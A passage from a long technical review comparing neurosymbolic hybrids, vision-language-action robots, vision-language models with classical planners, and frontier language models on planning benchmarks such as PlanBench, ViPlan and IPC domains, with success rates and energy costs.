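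Matthias Scheutz, who heads the Tufts laboratory, told Tech Briefs that the method is "not a solution across the board" and won't replace foundation models. But he also said that people now use these models in some cases where they shouldn't.

### Marcus's reading

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argues that the experiment extends an Apple study of language models on written Hanoi puzzles by showing that VLAs also handle small versions but fail on larger ones. He also concludes that a hybrid generalises far better, and that the hybrid uses far less energy because language models are an inefficient way to reason out a plan.

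The first conclusion fits the data badly. π0 struggled even with the small version, failing two thirds of the three-block puzzles although its training data included them. Most of these failures were missed grasps and misplaced blocks, which can't happen in a written puzzle. If a network fails even when given the right plan, that is weak evidence about whether networks can plan.

Marcus's argument about generalisation is stronger. The hybrid solved 78% of puzzles of a size it had never seen, while π0 repeated a routine that no longer applied. But the hybrid had a planner designed for exactly this kind of problem. Marcus acknowledges that the model is "purpose-built" and that a general system would have to work out what each situation requires.

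The hybrid saved energy by using small networks for small movements. Most of the VLA's energy went into running a network with billions of weights to move an arm, rather than into planning. The VLA that received ready-made plans had no planning to do, yet it still used 64.9 megajoules in training and 6.94 kilojoules per three-block episode, nearly as much as the other version. The symbols deserve some credit for the saving because the planner divided the task into pieces that small networks could handle, which is a different reason from the one Marcus gives.

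### Which parts a person can read

As in other hybrids, the plan and the domain model are explicit, but the detector and the diffusion skills are opaque neural networks. Duggan and colleagues count interpretability among the advantages of symbolic methods, but they don't print the rules the solver inferred or test whether people can follow them.

The VLA illustrates the complaint about opacity. It has no written plan, so the researchers had to judge its planning from how far the arm got. They could read the plan they gave to the other version, but they could not tell why the network ignored it and offer only a possible explanation.

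### Newer robot models

π0 came out in 2024, and robot control has improved a great deal since. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot systems by how often each outscores the others on the same benchmark. π0 led the ranking in October 2024. By November 2026, the leader was GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, with odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring it.

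More training can also greatly reduce the imprecision without adding symbols. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) starts with a lightly trained VLA that completed 17.3% of the long tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated household jobs. After reinforcement learning, it completed 97.6%, still working only from text and images. The 34% in the Tufts experiment therefore looks more like a result of light fine-tuning than a limit of VLAs, although more training would also have used more energy.

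Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, however. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports a run in which a VLA succeeded in none of 640 attempts and so never received a reward. The paper's own system splits the decision in two:

π(u, A | H) = π_high(u | H) · π_low(A | u, H)

Here H is what the robot has seen and done so far, u is a named step such as "pick", and A is a short series of movements. The upper part chooses the step, and the lower part chooses movements for it. Training both parts together produced 195 successes, while the ordinary VLA had none. π0 solved no four-block puzzles, so plain trial and error might also have left it with no successes.

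Other researchers also keep the VLA and add explicit structure on top of it. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) find that VLAs manage short skills but are still brittle in long procedures. For jobs such as handling surgical instruments, the researchers add a graph of how actions depend on each other and a memory of what the robot has already done.

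Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way but uses networks for both parts. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces the company's most capable VLA so far. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, one model kept track of the workflow while the new VLA moved a humanoid robot's arms and hands. The robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, but Google did not disclose the number of attempts.

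That 96% and the hybrid's 95% measure success at very different tasks. Real brackets in a bin are harder to grasp than four familiar blocks in a simulator, but putting them in a given order takes much less planning than Towers of Hanoi. Success also varies widely between jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time. The previous model had failed every attempt at both. An earlier Google model, Gemini Robotics 2, scored 74.2% on general pick-and-place with arms of the same make as the simulated one at Tufts, according to company figures in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

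General-purpose language models instead control robots by writing code. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave each model five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid, then tested it on ten new scenes. The model could keep only its own notes and programs from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano and at adding a number on an abacus, both of which require working out an answer and then carrying it out. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got all the laundry into the washing machine.

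Like π0's failures on three blocks, these came more from trouble manipulating objects than from deciding what to do. None of the tasks resembles a fifteen-move puzzle, so they don't show whether such a model would solve the four-block tower. The model's programs are at least explicit and readable, unlike a VLA's movements.

The newer systems have not obviously closed the gap in resource use. Playground found that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in its ranking, and that each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees. The Tufts hybrid needed about 43 seconds per three-block episode and no graphics card, though its simulated puzzle was much easier.

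## Vision-language models that read a scene for a planner

VisualPredicator used a vision-language model (VLM) both to invent predicates and to decide from images when they were true, and it had more trouble with the second task. Many newer systems use the VLM only for that second task, while people write the predicates and operators and a classical planner chooses the steps. Because a VLM has already learned from a vast range of pictures, nobody has to do what SDRL's designers did and program a detector for each new world. The alternative is to show the VLM the image and the goal and ask it for the whole plan.

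### From questions to a plan

Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, compared the two approaches on the same simulated tasks. Their planner-based system works in a loop:

1. A program lists every statement that could be true of the objects and turns each into a yes-or-no question. For example, `(holding bowl)` becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?"
2. The VLM answers each question from the current image, and its answers form the starting state.
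3. The planner Fast Downward searches for a plan.
4. Before each action, the VLM answers questions about the preconditions. Afterwards, it answers questions about the expected effects.
5. If an answer differs from what the operator requires, the program asks all the questions again and the planner makes a new plan.

In the direct version, the VLM receives the image, the goal, a description of the possible actions and a record of failed actions. It writes a plan or just the next action. After the simulator carries out one action, the VLM decides again from a new image. Both systems can therefore recover from mistakes. Merler's team point out that an earlier comparison, DKPROMPT, let only the planner-based system replan, so the large advantage it found for planners is hard to interpret.

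ViPlan has two worlds with 75 tasks each. In Blocksworld, the only action moves the top block of one column to another column, and everything is visible. In the household world, a robot sorts books, packs food or locks windows, and it sees only part of the home. The simulator gives both systems the facts about what is out of view. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over five open models with 27 to 78 billion weights and over four versions of each approach.

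| Tasks | Planner-based | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, simple | 67 | 22 |
| Blocksworld, medium | 47 | 6 |
| Blocksworld, hard | 24 | 1 |
| **Blocksworld, all** | **46** | **9** |
| Household, simple | 11 | 58 |
| Household, medium | 1 | 27 |
| Household, hard | 3 | 18 |
| **Household, all** | **5** | **34** |

Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. With the basic planner-based version, InternVL3.5 solved 83% of the Blocksworld tasks and Gemma-3 only 7%. The averages are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose these five models from 21 by their scores on the same tasks.

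OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same reversal. It solved 69% of the Blocksworld tasks with the planner and 13% without it, but only 5% of the household tasks with the planner and 55% without it. The 13% may understate what such models can do, because GPT-5.2 had to give its plan without first writing out any reasoning. When the older GPT-4.1 was allowed to write out its reasoning, its Blocksworld score without the planner rose from 11% to 48%, still below the 75% it scored with the planner. Written reasoning did not consistently help the five open models.

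### Why the ranking changed

Merler and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between the two kinds of task. Nothing about a purple block suggests where it belongs, so a system has to see the blocks accurately and keep track of every move. Household tasks follow familiar routines that appear often in a VLM's training text.

They tested this by giving InternVL3.5 a blank image and leaving the text unchanged. Its direct score in Blocksworld fell from 16% to 4%. In the household world it stayed at 24%, and on the simple tasks it rose from 44% to 64%. The planner-based system fell to zero in both worlds. Much of the direct approach's household success therefore came from the text and general knowledge, so that success is weak evidence that a VLM can plan from images.

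The planner-based system failed in the household world because the VLM misread the scene. In Blocksworld, the stronger models were almost always right about which block was on which, but less reliable about whether a block was `clear`. In the household world, even the best models were right less than 90% of the time about whether something was open, within reach or next to something else. People can disagree about some of these answers, such as how close two objects must be to count as "next to" each other. With the basic version, the five models' overall accuracy on household questions ranged from 46% to 80%, depending on the model and difficulty.

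### How reading errors add up

A planner needs all the relevant facts to be right at once, so the formula pⁿ, used to estimate the robots' success at Towers of Hanoi, applies here too. With 20 facts, 98% accuracy on each and independent errors, the whole state has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of being right, so about one state in three contains at least one error.

| Accuracy per fact | 20 facts | 60 facts | 120 facts |
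|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 98% | 67% | 30% | 9% |
| 99% | 82% | 55% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 89% |

These fact counts are realistic. In ViPlan's Blocksworld, three blocks and four columns give 21 statements that matter to the planner, and six blocks give 60. An episode can require up to 120 answers.

Actual success rates can be higher or lower than the formula gives. InternVL3.5 answered 98% of the questions on hard Blocksworld tasks correctly and solved 60% of the tasks, twice the 30% the formula gives for 60 facts. Results can exceed the formula because some errors concern blocks that the plan never touches, and later checks can catch others. But Gemma-3 answered 96% of the questions on simple tasks correctly and solved only 20% of the tasks, compared with the 42% the formula gives.

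One reason for such shortfalls is that errors repeat. The researchers ran the models without randomness, so the same question about the same image always got the same answer. In one episode, the VLM wrongly answered that an orange block was not the topmost in its column, so the planner could never move it and the task reached a dead end. In another, the VLM mistook an open window for a closed one, so the planner chose to open it, which was impossible. Such a failure leaves the scene unchanged, so the system can keep trying the same action. Adding a note about the failure to the VLM's next prompt made little difference.

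### Planning with uncertain facts

A yes-or-no answer also throws away how uncertain the VLM was. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, keep that information. Their system, RoVLaP, takes the probabilities that the VLM assigns to "true" and "false" as its next word and calculates

p = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false))

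If the most likely answer is "null", meaning not enough evidence, the system sets p to 0.5, which leaves its earlier estimate unchanged. Otherwise it multiplies the odds from successive images. For example, if the system starts from even odds, two readings of 80% (4 to 1 each) give combined odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%.

The system then collects the most likely states until their combined probability passes a chosen threshold. A planner looks for one plan that works from every collected state. For example, if a bowl may be inside a closed cabinet, the plan opens the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is there.

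Azran's team ran ViPlan's household tasks with GPT-4.1 and removed the information about hidden objects. The table again gives the percentage solved.

| Tasks | RoVLaP | Yes-or-no facts | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86.7 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Medium | 57.1 | 21.4 | 7.1 |
| Hard | 66.7 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only 15, 14 and 9 tasks, but RoVLaP's lead is large. GPT-4.1 planning directly solved 88%, 52% and 36% in ViPlan, where it received the facts about hidden objects in words. The direct approach's advantage in the household world seems to depend partly on that help. The two experiments differ in other ways too, since the yes-or-no system did better here than in ViPlan despite having less information.

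Azran and colleagues also prove that repeatedly observing an unchanged scene eventually produces a plan that works from the true state, according to the written rules. The proof assumes that each fact is visible often enough and that, whenever it is visible, the VLM favors the right answer by at least some fixed margin. A VLM that classifies the open window as closed from every angle violates the second assumption, and more images would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer.

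### Searching without written operators

All these systems depend on rules that people wrote in PDDL, but VLMs can do some of this writing. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025), the VLM writes the starting state and goal as a PDDL file, and Fast Downward uses the file and correct operators to find a plan. This clearly outperformed having the VLM plan directly. The weaker models were limited by their difficulty in reading the relations between objects, which the stronger ones had largely overcome. In *Simulation to Rules* (2025), VLMs also write the operators, using a description of the domain and one image.

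*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) plans without written operators. The VLM first lists the objects in the scene, each with a name and a type. It then fills in the predicates, and a filter on its output allows only listed objects of the right type, so it can't produce a malformed statement. To plan, the system uses a simulator to get the states that one action could lead to. It explores the states with the fewest unmet goal statements first. When many states tie, it prefers those with new combinations of facts.

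People still supply the simulator, the types, the predicates and up to ten examples for each prompt. The simulator contains the rules of the world, so the system still needs those rules in some form, though not in PDDL. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have an accurate simulator of it.

The next table compares this search with a VLM that wrote a complete plan in one attempt. The reading score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and invented facts. The other columns give the percentage of problems solved.

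| Domain | Reading score | SYMBOLIZER | With VLM search guide | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 2D drawings | 0.98 | 95 | 100 | 40 |
| Hanoi, 2D drawings | 0.90 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Hanoi with colored disks, 2D | 0.84 | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Blocks, 3D | 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| Hanoi, 3D | 0.76 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Kitchen | 0.70 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

The direct planner had no chance to correct itself, while the search could try actions in the simulator. Some of the gap between them therefore comes from feedback rather than the use of symbols.

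For the fourth column, the researchers had a VLM judge which states looked promising, instead of counting unmet goals. Five of the six results stayed the same, and the researchers conclude that the VLM guide added nothing meaningful. In four domains the plain search had little or no room to improve. The other two, 3D Hanoi and the kitchen, had the lowest reading scores. This suggests that their failures came from misread scenes, which a better search guide can't fix.

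On ViPlan, SYMBOLIZER solved 100%, 100% and 76% of the simple, medium and hard Blocksworld tasks, and 92%, 88% and 40% of the household ones. Azirar and colleagues report these as the best results at every level, but the figures they compare against are lower than the best in ViPlan's own tables, which are 100%, 100% and 68% for Blocksworld and 92%, 72% and 36% for the household tasks. Each level has 25 tasks, so the difference between 40% and 36% is one task. SYMBOLIZER read the starting states of the household tasks from text, so those results don't test vision.

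### A small model with rules and search

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) separates exploration from planning. In the first phase, the VLM explores the home by choosing from a short list of skills, such as going to an object, opening it or looking around. It also proposes facts, such as that an apple is in the fridge. A control program accepts a fact about an object's location only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it.

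The second phase uses no images. A language model writes the plan one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and the PDDL rules remove every token that can't lead to a possible action:

p′(v) ∝ p(v) · allowed(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, and allowed(v) is 1 if v can continue an action whose preconditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the goal is to put a wineglass in the dishwasher. While the state contains `closed dishwasher`, the model can't write `putin wineglass dishwasher` and has to open the door first. This makes every plan executable according to the rules, but not necessarily useful. A tree search therefore compares continuations, using estimates of the distance to the goal like those in FF.

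The researchers tested the agent on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, two household simulators. ALFWorld requires more searching and includes jobs such as heating or cleaning an object before putting it away. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with model sizes in billions of weights.

| System | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, Qwen3.5 4B | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Hybrid, Qwen3.5 9B | 99.5 | 97.8 |
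| Hybrid, Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Direct, Qwen3.5 4B | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Direct, Qwen3.5 27B | 62.5 | 26.9 |
| Direct, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 50.8 |

The smallest hybrid scored 32.0 points higher in VirtualHome and 63.4 points higher in ALFWorld than the 27-billion-parameter model planning directly. But the hybrid relied on people to supply the complete PDDL rules for each simulator, fixed facts about the domain, and the program that controls exploration. A parser also took the goals from the benchmarks' symbolic annotations. The direct models received the goal in words, the same kind of camera views, and feedback on whether each action had worked.

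Another test shows how much the rules and the search contributed. All four versions used the 27-billion-parameter model and the state from the first phase.

| Second phase | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| With rules | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| With search | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| With rules and search | 99.0 | 95.5 |

Either addition was enough in VirtualHome, but in ALFWorld the model needed both, even though it already had the facts and a description of the actions. Albinhassan and colleagues did not run an ordinary classical planner on the same states. Successful plans in ALFWorld averaged eight actions, which is short for such a planner, so it isn't clear that the second phase needs a language model.

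### Whether stronger models have caught up

In VirtualHome, a stronger VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, nearly matched the smallest hybrid. With extended reasoning, it averaged 87.2% over three further runs, which is not significantly different from the hybrid's 94.5%. In ALFWorld it averaged 55.0%, still far behind.

Newer models are also better at planning from images without a planner. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 VLMs on 699 questions about physical scenes. On multi-step planning, Qwen3.8-Max scored 81.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.0%, while InternVL3.5 30B and Qwen3-VL 30B, two of the models Merler's team had screened, scored 13.9% and 15.7%. The progress is uneven, since Kimi-K3 scored 63.5% on planning overall but only 10% on rearranging objects.

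Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on spatial questions, such as combining several views of a scene, scoring 66.4% and 56.4%. The two sets of questions may not be equally hard, but a planner would not help with the spatial ones. Reading scenes better would improve hybrids as well as direct planning, so rising scores alone don't show that the planner has become unnecessary. None of these teams ran the strongest models of late 2026 with and without a planner on the same tasks. All of their tests also involve reading a scene, unlike tests in which a language model plans from written PDDL.

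### Finding and correcting a misread fact

A VLM that plans directly also gives readable output, a list of named actions, but the hybrid adds the facts behind the plan. For the orange block, an engineer can compare `clear(orange)` with the image, change it from false to true and run the planner again. If the other facts and the rules are right, the new plan will be valid. In one of Merler and colleagues' examples, a VLM planning directly alternated between two impossible moves. An engineer could see that the moves were impossible but would have no listed fact to correct.

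The explicit state also helped Albinhassan's team trace the hybrids' failures. On average, the hybrids failed on 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks because the first phase had produced a wrong or incomplete state. Only about 1% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the first phase. Small objects, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop, caused some of the errors.

The researchers looked at the pictures and attributed the error to low contrast. The fork is missing from the facts, but the facts don't show why the network missed it. Asking the VLM for its reasons doesn't settle the matter. For the open window, it wrote that the panes were aligned with no visible gap. That text comes from the same opaque network and may not describe what led to the answer. An engineer can correct the entry for this window, but the entry doesn't show which other windows the VLM will misread.

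## Language models compared with classical planners

A hybrid that reads a scene from images can fail before planning begins. When the task is already written in PDDL, that source of error is gone, so comparing a language model with a classical planner tests only planning. Language models did much worse than classical planners in 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 the best of them solved slightly more tasks than the best planner.

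### The claim that language models can't plan

Much of the early evidence came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) objected that most claims about planning by language models rested on commonsense tasks, where a model may recall a plan from its training text. Their benchmark uses about 26,250 prompts to test eight abilities, such as writing a plan, predicting the result of a series of actions and replanning after an unexpected change. The tasks come from the blocks world and Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages. The best-known part is a set of 600 blocks-world tasks with three to five blocks each.

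A typical prompt contains the rules in English, one solved task and a new task. A program then translates the model's answer back into PDDL and checks it. In one sample, a yellow block started on an orange one and a red block on a blue one, and the goal was to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block away, but then unnecessarily moved the red block to the table before stacking the orange one on it. The plan counted as correct because it reached the goal, although it took six steps when four were enough.

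GPT-4 wrote correct plans for 34% of the 600 tasks, and the older InstructGPT-3 did so for 7%. GPT-4 correctly predicted the outcome of a given series of actions only 32% of the time, even though this requires applying the rules without choosing any actions.

The benchmark also has disguised versions, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of actions, predicates and objects. A classical planner handles the original and disguised versions identically. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4's score fell to 4% with misleading words and 2% with random strings. Changing the names should not affect a model that derives its plans from the stated rules, so the researchers concluded that the models relied mainly on matching patterns. Training the older GPT-3 on 1,000 solved blocks tasks raised its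 score to only about 20%.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems even when given the key for translating the disguised names back into ordinary ones. This partly answers the objection that bad names make any text harder to follow.

The same paper tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write long private reasoning before it answers. The table gives the percentage of the 600 tasks solved, using the better of the results with and without a solved example in the prompt.

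| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.7 | 3.5 | not given |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |
| Fast Downward (planner) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), reports that o1-preview also solved 94% of 200 tasks in a domain with more possible actions at each step, and 52% of the disguised ones.

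The simple form of the claim no longer held after o1. The group shifted its criticism to reliability, cost and guarantees, where it still had good evidence. o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger blocks tasks that needed at least 20 steps. When given 100 tasks with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54. It also declared 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible when they used random names.

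### Two ways to combine a model and a planner

The 2023 paper from Kambhampati's group divides planning into two parts. The first is knowing which actions exist and what they do. Language models have learned a great deal about this from the web, and the group never argued that they are useless for planning. The second is arranging the actions so that no step undoes something a later step needs, which is what classical planners do. The researchers suggest that a model's plan for a wedding looks convincing because nobody strictly checks it for such conflicts.

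Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a hybrid on this division in *LLM+P*:

1. A person writes the domain model in PDDL once.
2. A user describes a task in English. The language model, which has seen one example of such a translation, writes the objects, starting state and goal in PDDL.
3. A classical planner finds a plan.
4. The language model translates the plan back into English.

The language model makes no planning decisions here. If it leaves a block out of the starting state, the planner returns a correct plan for the wrong task, much as it does when a vision-language model misreads an image.

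LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues set out in 2024, reverses the roles. The language model proposes a whole plan, and exact checkers test it. If the plan fails, the checkers return the error and the model tries again. For the three-block tower, the model might begin with "pick up A", and a checker would report that A isn't clear because B is on top of it. The system returns a plan only when it passes every check.

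The researchers had already tested both forms of help in the 2023 paper. When VAL, a standard plan checker, repeatedly reported errors to the model, the model produced more correct plans. LPG, a planner that repairs flawed plans, needed fewer search steps when it started from GPT's plan than from an empty or random one. The researchers insisted on using a program as the checker because a person who keeps pointing out mistakes may end up doing the planning. They compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

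According to the 2024 paper, LLM-Modulo solved 82% of a subset of the blocks tasks and 70% of the Logistics tasks. For the remaining tasks, the user gets no plan, which is usually better than a wrong one. LLM-Modulo needs only a way to check plans, so it can enforce requirements that are awkward to write in PDDL, such as a traveller's budget.

### Hanoi on paper

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, is the Apple study that Marcus linked to the Tufts robot experiment. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step, including Towers of Hanoi, a blocks puzzle and a river crossing. The models solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method for Towers of Hanoi hardly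 helped.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), is by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author. He pointed out that some of the river crossings have no solution, since six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. He also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the amount of text a model could output, since fifteen disks take 32,767 moves. Models succeeded when he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves.

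The point about river crossings is decisive for those puzzles. The point about output length applies only to the largest towers, because eight disks need just 255 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, found that models still struggled at around eight disks when they could answer in stages. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Lawsen's program test is weak evidence of planning, because the Hanoi program appears in many textbooks.

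Accuracy can drop suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. If a model writes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, the formula pⁿ gives a 77% chance of finishing eight disks and only 36% for ten. A program that follows the method exactly makes no such errors, so a user who needs the whole list of moves has a good reason to run the program. But this difference is weak evidence about whether the model understood the puzzle.

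### The 2026 comparison

Newer models can write long plans without errors. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found several valid plans with more than 500 steps. Their 2026 paper, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, extends the study.

They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in the blocks world and 78 boxes in Sokoban. Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. They also made a second version of each task with all names replaced by random strings.

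The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360. LAMA is a strong classical planner from 2010. The rows for LAMA, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 come from the 2025 version of the study.

| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
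| GPT-3.5 | 0 | not given |

Gemini solved 11 more tasks, or 68% against 65%. With one attempt per task, another run might reverse the order, so "rival" is accurate. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved no tasks, so the change over time is much larger than this uncertainty. The latest model with published results on these tasks appears to be Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra and other models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

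### Where each side leads

The totals hide large differences between domains. These are the 2025 figures, out of 45 tasks each.

| Domain | Task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | rearrange towers | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | paint a floor pattern | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | run an elevator | 45 | 35 | 28 |
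| Rovers | collect samples and images | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to their goals | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | collect tools, tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 21 |

In the 2026 version, planners still led in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. Miconic is conceptually easy because the elevator can always fetch another passenger, but LAMA's longest plan there has 1,438 steps, and one wrong step makes a plan invalid. Sokoban is hard because boxes can get stuck, so a solver may have to explore many alternatives, which a planner does very fast.

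The Spanner planning domain shows how a planner can lose on an easy task. A worker walks down a corridor towards some loose nuts, picking up spanners on the way. Each spanner works only once, and the worker can't walk back. A person would pick up enough spanners before going on.

The usual simplification, which ignores everything an action deletes, can't represent either restriction. A used spanner stays usable in the simplified task, so one spanner seems to be enough for every nut. The heuristic therefore doesn't penalize walking past the others, and the planner detects the dead end only after much wasted search. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks. This is stronger evidence of a weakness in one family of heuristics than of difficult reasoning by the model, but a user who needed a plan for these tasks would still prefer GPT-5's.

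### How much the names still matter

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were replaced with random strings, while GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. The argument from PlanBench that models fail without familiar words therefore no longer applies to the best model. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more blocks world tasks with random names (28) than with the original names (21), though it wrote considerably more reasoning for the tasks with random names.

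However, Corrêa and colleagues found that the models often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random strings that disguised them. Four operators that lift and stack things strongly suggest the blocks world, whatever their names. A model that recognises the domain can apply a strategy it already has, so its score on disguised tasks doesn't purely measure reasoning from unfamiliar rules. Still, recognising a familiar structure takes more than matching words, and GPT-4 benefited little even when the researchers gave it the translation.

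Weaker models still depend heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed increasing shares of the symbols in the same 40 blocks tasks. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 47.5% with half the symbols renamed and 40% with all of them renamed. Renaming didn't change the shortest plans, so only the vocabulary can explain the drop.

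A hybrid can recover much of this loss. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system built on Qwen3-32B, another fairly small open model. The system solved 99.7% of ordinary blocks tasks, 74.0% of those with misleading names and 78.7% of those with random ones. Language models planning directly solved none of the renamed tasks in that comparison.

### What a guarantee means for a user

Planning researchers distinguish three properties, and Katz, Kokel and colleagues, in *Position*, warn that they are not interchangeable:

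- **Soundness** means that every plan the system returns is valid.
- **Completeness** means that the system finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory.
- **Optimality** means that no cheaper plan exists than the one it returns.

A language model alone has none of these properties, but soundness is easy to add because checking a plan step by step takes far less work than finding one. In the 2026 comparison, VAL checked the plans, so the model and checker together were sound.

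Checking a model's plans cannot show that a task is impossible or that a plan is the shortest. If a model finds no plan, the user doesn't learn whether the task is impossible or the model gave up too early. Valmeekam and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants to certify that no sequence of steps lets an attacker into a network. A model's failed attempt is useless for that purpose, while a complete planner that has exhausted every possibility provides a proof. A checker would also accept GPT-4's six-step plan for the orange block, even though four steps suffice.

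These advantages are smaller in practice than in theory. Completeness assumes unlimited time, and the best planner left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved. LAMA ran in a mode that stops at the first plan it finds, so its plans were not guaranteed to be the shortest. All three properties also hold only for the problem as the PDDL describes it, as Latplan's invalid plans showed.

### What the plans cost

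LAMA used one processor core and at most 8 gigabytes of memory, with up to 30 minutes per task. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights and needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of graphics memory. Google and OpenAI don't publish what hardware their models run on, but they certainly use large clusters of GPUs.

The 2025 experiments were nevertheless inexpensive, at about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for R1. If those sums cover both versions of all 360 tasks, GPT-5 cost 14 cents per attempt and 28 cents per valid plan. In 2024, o1-preview cost 42 cents and took an average of 40 seconds per task, on tasks with only three to five blocks. Fast Downward solved the same tasks in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

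A cost of 28 cents is trivial for a factory that needs one schedule a day, but it matters for a robot that replans every few seconds or a program that tests millions of network configurations. The comparison favours the planner in one respect, because somebody had already written the PDDL model. Writing the model is usually the expensive part, and an engineer would charge far more than 28 cents to do it.

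### When the model writes the PDDL

If language models could write PDDL reliably, people would no longer have to write it by hand, which is the most laborious part of building a hybrid system. Two 2026 workshop papers from Queen's University in Canada measured how close language models are to doing this.

In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu (2026) had nine models translate English descriptions of about 100 domains into PDDL. The table shows how often a standard program could read the resulting file, averaged over the models.

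| Method | First attempt | After up to three corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file at once | 32.4% | 87.0% |
| One action at a time | 64.9% | 93.3% |
| Each part of each action separately | 61.1% | 92.7% |

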